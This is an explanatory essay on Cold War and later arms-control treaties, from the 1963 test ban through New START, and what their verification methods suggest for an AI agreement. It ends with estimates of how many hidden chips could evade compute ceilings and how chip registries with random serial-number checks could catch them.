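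Khrushchev thought that inspectors would be spies. His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, likewise says that inspections might have exposed the Soviet Union's "vastly exaggerated claims" about its deliverable nuclear weapons. A government may therefore have more to hide from inspectors when it is behind.

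In October 1962 Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the nuclear missiles it was installing in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. As the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons. Kennedy replied that they might now make "real progress in this vital field", according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the State Department's published records.

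On 19 December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963) that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. By Dean's account in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, he answered "emphatically no" when asked about two or three. No American record of the conversation survives, so historians cannot easily tell who misunderstood whom.

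Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet side would not discuss more than three. Khrushchev thought he had already made a concession by accepting any inspections, while Kennedy thought the Soviets owed him one because he had halved his own demand. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area each inspection team could search, who would serve on it, and which tremors would justify a visit. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

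Soviet officials proposed using sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", instead of foreign staff. Kennedy welcomed the idea but objected that the three proposed sites were outside the main earthquake zones, where the stations were most needed. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. American scientists still thought the boxes could not replace on-site inspections.

### June 1963: a speech and a telegraph line

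Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to Khrushchev in April, and the three leaders agreed in private letters to hold high-level talks in Moscow. The American magazine editor Norman Cousins, who had met Khrushchev secretly, also carried messages. Kennedy's speech on 10 June included some of Cousins's language.

In the speech, *American University Commencement* (Kennedy, 1963), Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Cold War. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union had lost at least 20 million people in the Second World War, and argued that even hostile nations can be relied on to keep treaties that serve their interests. He then announced the Moscow talks and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere.

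The promise limited the United States less than it seemed to. Kennedy made it partly because officials expected a new Soviet test series soon, while the United States would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964, according to an internal memorandum from that August, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. Few people in the government knew about the announcements in advance, so opponents had little time to object.

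The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and allowed newspapers to print it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that Khrushchev later told an American envoy it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

Ten days after the speech, the two governments signed an agreement to set up the hotline. Leaders had struggled to exchange messages quickly during the missile crisis, and the new link gave them a telegraph circuit with a radio backup. The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963, copy held by the Federation of American Scientists) required each government to keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

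The Americans saw no need to list every situation in which the leaders might use the hotline. The AI incident channel of 2026 also has no published list of such situations, but the hotline at least had a named recipient at each end. The United States used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*.

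### Ten days in Moscow

Kennedy chose Averell Harriman, an experienced diplomat who had met Khrushchev before, to lead the American team. Harriman was not optimistic, and some colleagues doubted that a partial ban was worth much. But on 2 July, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had rejected a similar British and American draft the previous August.

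Kennedy told Harriman to seek a complete ban first and to accept a partial one if that failed. On his way to Moscow, Harriman stopped in London, where he and Macmillan agreed to try to keep the test ban separate from other disputes, as he reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Harriman, 1963).

When talks began on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The British and Americans proposed safeguards against spying, and he compared these to a cat's promise not to eat mice. A complete ban was out of reach, so the negotiators turned to the partial ban and settled three other disputes:

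- Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances. The Americans said they would have to consult their allies, and he accepted a mention of it in the final communiqué.
- The Americans wanted an explicit right to leave the treaty if someone else's nuclear test threatened their security. The Soviet side thought this pointed too obviously at China. The final text lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests.
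- The American draft allowed explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. Harriman gave this up in return for the withdrawal clause.

The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and their foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

### Banning what could be seen

The treaty has no inspectors, control posts or international agency. President Kennedy said in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963) that it "prohibits only those tests that we ourselves can police". Each country would rely on its own aircraft and instruments, an approach known in later treaties as national technical means.

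Kennedy admitted that a country might still hide a small test in the lower atmosphere or far out in space. He argued that few would try, because they could do almost the same experiment more cheaply and legally underground. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspectors and gave the weapons laboratories a lawful alternative to cheating.

An AI agreement on the same principle would cover large data centres and leave out whatever outsiders could not observe. A ban on visible nuclear tests dealt directly with the danger because fallout was both the harm people wanted to stop and the evidence that someone had tested. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are calculating, so a limit on what outsiders can see might fail to address the worst risks.

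### Winning the Senate

The treaty needed approval from two-thirds of the senators voting. Kennedy's senior advisers met to discuss Congress on 21 July, before Harriman had finished negotiating, and Kennedy sent several senators to Moscow for the signing.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April they had insisted that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead. Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Harriman met them to explain that the treaty would not stop the country from using nuclear weapons in a war. On 12 August the Chiefs agreed to support it if the government adopted four safeguards:

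- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
- well-supported weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere;
- better monitoring of other countries.

Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's aides, later said they had charged a "high price". The third safeguard alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993.

Kennedy also appealed to the public. In his televised address on 26 July he spoke about cancer and leukaemia in children, who "have no lobby here in Washington". Cousins helped organise the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which recruited business, religious and scientific leaders and paid for advertisements. Kennedy met the organisers in August and advised them on whom to approach. Their main opponents were right-wing Republicans and the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. By September about 80%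 of Americans approved of the treaty, according to a Harris poll, up from roughly half in July.

On 24 September, after nearly three weeks of debate, the Senate approved the test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than Kennedy needed. It entered into force on 10 October.

### What the treaty changed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, which was a large gain for public health. Burr and Montford cite a tentative 2001 US government study, which found that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. Tests had almost doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, and it began to fall within a couple of years of the treaty.

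The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The American and Soviet governments moved their tests underground and carried out more than a thousand there over the following decades. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The safeguards that won over the Joint Chiefs had committed the United States to continued testing, and once the fallout stopped, the public had less reason to demand a complete ban. Diplomats did not finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it.

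Kennedy had also hoped to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, above all to China. He told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more tests in the atmosphere by 1980. Kennedy had also hinted at technical help for France if its president, Charles de Gaulle, gave up atmospheric tests. De Gaulle refused any aid that came with conditions, and France carried out 50 such tests in the South Pacific. More than 100 other countries signed the treaty, most of which had no nuclear weapons.

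### Did it take the missile crisis?

The Cuban missile crisis clearly helped. Both leaders mentioned arms control in the letters that ended it, and within two months Khrushchev had gone from refusing all inspections to accepting two or three. But fear of war was probably not enough by itself, since the talks in January 1963 failed and by March Khrushchev was again refusing to compromise.

By July 1963 the Soviet Union was also quarrelling openly with China, and Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate the Chinese. Both superpowers had recently finished large test series. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised him that the United States was ahead in most of the weapons that mattered, so a ban would help preserve its lead. If McNamara was right, Khrushchev accepted a treaty that favoured his rival, perhaps because he could still try to catch up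 by testing underground.

People who expect an AI disaster to push Trump and Xi into a deal can take only limited encouragement from 1963, because the agreement came nine months after the missile crisis and built on earlier proposals. Eisenhower had first proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the draft that Harriman took to Moscow was almost a year old.

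## Which later arms agreements held, and which were broken?

After the 1963 test ban, governments agreed to limit missiles, missile defences, biological weapons and uranium enrichment. The two main missile treaties between Washington and Moscow each lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew. The Soviet Union had cheated on the first, and the United States accused Russia of cheating on the second. The Soviet Union also secretly violated the biological weapons ban on a huge scale. Iran broadly kept to its 2015 nuclear deal until the United States abandoned it.

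| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | Who cheated or left | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers, and defences against missiles | Satellites and other remote methods | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar. The United States left the defence treaty in 2002 | The Senate approved the treaty, but a later president wanted missile defences |
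| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers, bombers and missiles with several warheads | The same, with rules to make counting easier | Each side accused the other of violations. The United States stopped observing the limits in 1986 | The Senate never voted |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, visiting inspectors and permanent teams at factory gates | The United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, and left in 2019 | The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 |
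| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme | The United States rejected an inspection system in 2001 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Uranium enrichment | Cameras, seals and near-daily inspections | The United States left in 2018. Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 | Congress never approved it, and the next president cancelled it |

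### Counting missiles from space

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. Negotiators limited things that satellites could photograph, which avoided the dispute over inspectors that had held up the test ban. Silos for long-range missiles, for example, are deep concrete shafts that take months to build and can't be moved.

The United States obtained its first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, three months after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane. That first satellite mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. Soviet diplomats at first called such satellites illegal, but they dropped the complaint once Soviet satellites were working.

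President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles, and a later protocol cut this to 100. The idea was that if neither country could block a retaliatory strike, neither would dare to strike first or need more missiles to get through the other's defenses. The other agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the totals as 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones, with separate limits for submarines.

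The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Federation of American Scientists text) let each country check the other by "national technical means". Neither country could interfere with the other's use of those means or deliberately hide things from them. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting this precedent. The treaty doesn't mention satellites, and the US government did not publicly admit to having photographic ones until 1978. The treaty also let each country keep its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

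SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, which added 1,100 warheads without any new silos. An AI agreement that froze the number of chips would have the same weakness if better training methods got more out of each chip.

The two governments also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise complaints in private. When American satellite images showed what looked like extra missile silos, Soviet officials said they were underground command posts, and later evidence supported this. Soviet officials objected to shelters the US Air Force had put over its silos during building work, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. According to the official American history, every Soviet activity the United States questioned either stopped or proved less worrying once the Americans had more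 information.

The commission could not impose penalties (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under President Ronald Reagan, thought it had settled complaints mainly by accepting what the Soviet Union had already done. Both descriptions may be fair, since a private forum is good at clearing up misunderstandings but can do little when a government cheats deliberately.

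### SALT II, the treaty that nobody ratified

In June 1979 Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II. It limited each country to 2,400 launchers and bombers, a ceiling due to fall to 2,250, and to 1,200 launchers for missiles with several warheads.

Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so the negotiators agreed on a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. This overstated some forces, but nobody had to look inside a missile. The official history held by the Federation of American Scientists also describes a promise not to encode radio signals from test flights if this would hamper verification. An AI agreement could use a similar counting rule, treating every data centre able to train a frontier model as if it were training one.

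Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. The Senate never returned to the treaty, which remained unratified, but each government said it would observe the limits as long as the other did. Reagan had criticised SALT during his election campaign, according to the Office of the Historian, but he largely kept to the limits until May 1986, almost seven years after the treaty was signed and five months after it was due to expire. He then cited Soviet violations and said he would no longer base decisions on "a flawed SALT II Treaty", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*.

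### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty required each country to place new early-warning radars on its borders, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior could also guide interceptors towards incoming missiles. Such a radar would take years to build, so the rule gave each side early notice if the other was building a forbidden defence system.

In July 1983 an American satellite found just such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that the radar had been under construction for several years, and attributed the delay in finding it to cloud and the long Arctic night.

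The CIA correctly concluded that the Krasnoyarsk radar filled a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the Soviet government had built it at an illegal site to save money. Michael Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that a legal site in the far north had terrible weather and no infrastructure. Hardliners in Washington, however, saw the radar as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. The CIA's report stayed secret until 2000, according to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010).

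Soviet officials claimed publicly that the radar tracked objects in space, but an adviser to the Communist Party leadership wrote privately in December 1986 that it broke the treaty. The US Senate voted 93 to 2 to call for its removal, and the House condemned the violation by 416 to 0, according to The American Presidency Project. In 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, arranged for members of Congress to visit the radar, and they came back with more than 1,000 photographs.

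The next year American officials said that new arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar came down, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The threat mattered because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted a treaty on long-range missiles. In October 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament, the newspaper reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Demolition began the following spring.

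Demolition of the radar began almost seven years after a satellite first photographed it. The United States could safely wait because the radar never operated, and one radar without interceptors could not have defended a country.

The ABM Treaty, by contrast, ended because President George W. Bush wanted defences against missiles from smaller states. On 13 December 2001 he gave the six months' notice that the treaty required. He did not ask the Senate, which had approved the treaty in 1972, for permission to leave.

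### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The NATO allies responded in 1979 by offering to negotiate limits on such missiles and threatening that, if the talks failed, the United States would put 572 of its own in Western Europe from 1983. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides have none. Soviet negotiators rejected this and walked out of the talks in November 1983 as the American missiles arrived.

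Talks resumed in 1985. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The summit failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's research on space-based missile defences to the laboratory. But the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* records that the two leaders made progress on medium-range missiles, settling on a limit of 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. Khrushchev had regarded on-site inspectors as spies, but the Soviet side now accepted intrusive on-site inspection in principle, according to the same document.

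In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from space defences, and in July he accepted a complete ban on them. A ban was also easier to check than a ceiling, because any missile an inspector found would prove cheating. Under a ceiling of 100, the inspector would have to establish that there were more than 100.

The treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, combined several kinds of checks:

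- Each government declared the number and location of its missiles and updated the figures every six months.
- Inspectors visited the declared sites to confirm the first set of figures, and later to confirm that each site had closed.
- They watched the other side destroy its missiles.
- For 13 years they could inspect declared sites, including closed ones, at short notice.
- Each country stationed up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

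The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile that looked like the SS-20 from outside. The inspectors lived beside the factory and checked any vehicle leaving it that was large enough to carry a banned missile. They could also X-ray part of a missile in its container, but could not enter the factory. Soviet inspectors did similar work at Magna, Utah.

None of these inspections covered sites that a government had not declared. The United States had originally asked for the right to search anywhere, but dropped the idea in 1987, when American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. American companies will probably change their minds in the same way about inspections under an AI agreement.

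By May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, so the Soviets gave up more than twice as many. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 on the condition that, before it took effect, Reagan got the Soviets to agree that several later clarifications were as binding as the treaty itself. Reagan's record as a critic of arms control probably reassured conservatives who would have distrusted the same text from Carter.

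The inspections ended in 2001, when the 13 years were up. In July 2014 the United States first accused Russia of violating the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. American officials later identified the weapon as the 9M729 cruise missile. They said Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and at short range from a mobile launcher. Together, they said, these tests produced a banned weapon. Russia said the missile's range was within the limit.

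President Trump suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left it that August. He also complained that it did not restrain China, which had hundreds of missiles of the kind it banned. Krepon guesses that Russian generals had always resented Gorbachev's concessions and wanted the weapons back. If so, the large Soviet cuts that made the treaty look so successful in 1991 may have contributed to its collapse.

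### A ban with no inspectors

Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned developing, producing and storing such weapons. Rosenberg notes in *Allergic Reaction* that the convention contained no verification measures. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

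The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and greatly expanded its own programme at about the same time. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this explanation plausible.

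Satellite photographs of the Soviet biological weapons institutes could not show what was being grown inside. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. It had lasted almost two decades because the participants kept quiet, which suggests that an AI agreement could not rely on whistleblowers to come forward quickly.

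In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add checks on compliance. Governments would have had to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits and allow investigations of suspected cheating. On 25 July 2001, after 23 negotiating sessions, the American ambassador Donald Mahley rejected the draft. The U.S. State Department (2001) said it added "nothing new to our verification capabilities". American officials also feared the draft would endanger secret defence research, commercial information and export controls, according to Kellerhals (2001).

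Laboratories are hard to inspect partly because nearly everything in them is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory use similar tanks and freezers, and an inspector who finds anthrax may have found a vaccine project. Staff can also sterilise a tank before a visit, then grow a new stock within days from one surviving vial. An inspector has to look at a laboratory's experiments and records to judge its purpose.

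Honest laboratories want to protect those records most. A drug company could lose a valuable strain of bacteria or a production method. A military laboratory might reveal which diseases its country cannot yet treat, or expose defensive work that looks offensive. In September 2001 the public learned that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to find out how well it would work.

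American officials therefore called the inspections too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for everyone else. Both complaints can be true, because rules loose enough to protect a company's secrets can also protect a weapons programme. Other governments thought the draft struck a reasonable balance despite its flaws, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The chairman saw no point in continuing without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse even if Washington had stayed.

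An AI data centre is dual-use in the same way, and its owner also has commercial reasons to keep visitors away.

### The Iran deal and a year's warning

Nuclear fuel is dual-use too, but it is easier to measure. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran said it was enriching uranium for peaceful purposes, but the deal did not depend on believing this. The negotiators tried to ensure that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one. Before the deal, the Obama administration estimated that this would take two or three months.

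This breakout time follows from simple arithmetic. Engineers measure enrichment work in "separative work units". Turning natural uranium into enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes a little over 5,000 units, and one of Iran's oldest centrifuges does slightly less than one unit a year. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of these centrifuges, so they would need a little over a year. Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which would shorten the time somewhat.

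The IAEA monitored Iran with cameras, electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Its inspectors also tracked uranium from the mine and centrifuge parts from the workshop, so Iran would have needed a second, hidden version of the whole supply chain to cheat secretly. If it cheated openly, other governments would have had about a year to respond.

President Barack Obama made the Iran nuclear deal a political commitment because he could not have won the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty. In September 2015, 58 senators supported moving to a vote on rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 required. Critics objected that many of the limits were temporary. The cap on centrifuges would have lapsed in January 2026, and the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb would then have started to shrink.

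Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA kept reporting that Iran was observing the main limits. Iran waited a year before exceeding them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, against the deal's limit of 3.67%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Enriching uranium to 60% takes roughly 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure, the stock was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and breakout time had fallen to a week or two.

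On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit, and the United States later joined the attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Before the attacks, inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They can no longer say where the uranium enriched to 60% is or what state it is in.

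Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the arrangement on 20 November, according to the text of the IAEA's latest report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Heavy fighting died down in April without a settlement. Iran's deputy foreign minister told an interviewer quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat that, apart from visits to the Bushehr power station, Iran is keeping inspectors out until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's other demands. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA meeting on 19 November.

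Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Both rounds of strikes followed critical IAEA findings, though this doesn't show that the inspectors helped plan them. But a government that thinks inspections may lead to air strikes has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. This is a problem for any AI agreement enforced by sabotage or military force, as MIRI's draft would be.

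### Why the missile treaties lasted longer

The missile treaties covered objects that people could count. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, as long as they have access to it, but measuring a stock of bacteria means little because a small sample can quickly be grown into a large one. AI chips are physical objects that inspectors could count like missiles, but a model's weights are as easy to copy as bacteria are to grow. Even an accurate count can measure the wrong thing. SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry.

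Violations of the missile treaties also took a long time to become dangerous. In 1985 Reagan's own arms control director said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. Negotiators with Iran had to create a delay by limiting the number of centrifuges. An AI agreement might need a similar delay, because a rival could erase a lead of four to seven months long before governments settled a dispute like the one about a radar, which took seven years. If chips were scarce enough that a secret training run took two years, inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding it in time.

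The ABM and INF treaties survived several changes of president, while the Iran deal ended 16 months after Obama left office. Senate approval probably helped the treaties last, since it showed that both political parties accepted them, but it did not prevent George W. Bush or Trump from withdrawing on their own authority. SALT II never had Senate approval, yet Reagan, who disliked it, kept to it well into his presidency because he thought mutual restraint served American interests.

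The United States formally ended the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, its part in the Iran deal and the informal observance of SALT II. It had a serious complaint about cheating only for SALT II and INF. In negotiations over AI, Chinese officials would have reason to worry about American withdrawal as well as the reliability of inspections. American officials could cite the Soviet violations at Krasnoyarsk and Biopreparat when asking a secretive one-party state for more than promises.

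### Nuclear arms control after New START

New START, which Obama signed with Russia in 2010, expired on 5 February 2026, although it seemed to have most of the advantages of the earlier missile treaties. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, allowed on-site inspections and had the Senate's approval.

Inspections under New START paused in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Both countries said they would still observe the numerical limits, and Putin later offered to keep observing them for a year after the treaty expired.

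Trump did not accept the offer. He called New START a "bad deal" and wanted a new treaty that included China, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The same article puts the American and Russian stockpiles at roughly 4,000 warheads each, while China may have about 1,000 by 2030. China still refuses to take part, and Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France.

In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal that the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. That period ended in August. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in their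 Shenzhen declaration but set no timetable for it, and the declaration did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

The 1963 test ban is still in force, but for the first time in more than half a century no treaty limits the size of the American and Russian arsenals. If the United States and Russia restarted talks, they could build on decades of shared definitions, counting rules and inspection manuals. The United States and China have never negotiated a limit on each other's nuclear forces, so officials working on an AI agreement between them would have no such shared rules to build on. But China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants since the late 1990s under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

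## Could a country hide the chips or data centres it promised to declare?

Almost every limit on training relies on governments to declare where their AI chips are. A country could declare most of its chips honestly and train a forbidden model on the rest. Inspectors would probably find a secret site with 100,000 leading chips. They might miss one with 10,000 if its owners hid it very carefully, and they could hardly tell a site with 1,000 from a hospital without going inside.

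### Chips, missiles and uranium

The missile treaties worked partly because silos are large, fixed and useless for anything else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that AI chips have some of the same advantages for an inspector. The supply chain depends on TSMC, three makers of fast memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Training a frontier model also takes a large building and a lot of power.

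In other ways chips are much harder to track than missiles. A server with eight of them fits in the back of a van. Most chips do ordinary civilian work, so owning them is no sign of bad intentions. Owners resell them and rent them out, and factories had shipped millions before any government considered a treaty.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the origin of many later proposals, compares chips to uranium instead, because both have peaceful and dangerous uses. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because each has its own serial number, whereas some uranium always sticks in pipes or leaves with the waste.

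Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that checking AI chips need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, but only if governments do substantial preparation first. They would need ways to inspect hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and a partial system of checks already running that they could extend quickly once leaders wanted an agreement.

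### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Suppose a country keeps back 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and runs them for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) at 40% of their capacity:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations

The hidden chips would pass the 10^24-operation ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement on the third day, but their full 100-day run would still be small by frontier standards. One public estimate puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, fourteen times as many as that run. Developers seldom publish figures for newer models, but the size of their data centres gives a rough indication. *Google Omaha*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that one Google site in Nebraska holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. In 100 days, that site could do about 7 × 10^26 operations, twenty times as many as the hidden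 chips.

Estimates of the power the hidden chips would draw depend on what they include. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which implies 13 MW for 10,000. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, allow for network switches and for newer chips that use more power, and their figures imply 15 to 20 MW. Even 20 MW is less than a tenth of the 237 MW at Omaha.

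How much a hidden site matters depends on the ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a hard limit on training compute, at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations. At 40% of capacity, hidden chips would take this long to reach each limit:

| Ceiling (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
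| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

If training runs were capped at 10^27 operations, inspectors could tolerate missing a site with 10,000 chips, because that site would need eight years to reach the cap. The drawback is that companies could legally train models with twice the compute used for Grok 4.

### Following chips from the factory

Under Shavit's plan, inspectors would count the chips coming off the production line, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines. Each company that handled the chips on the way to the buyer would take responsibility for them, and the last holder would be accountable for any that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, an international body would enter its serial number in a directory, and the owner would report any later sale or damage.

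Inspectors could check the directory by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had registered five million and moved the same number, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks. Either number is manageable, but the checks would work only if the country couldn't return a chip before the inspector arrived or plausibly claim that it broke. Shavit proposes that inspectors investigate any owner who loses a large number of chips.

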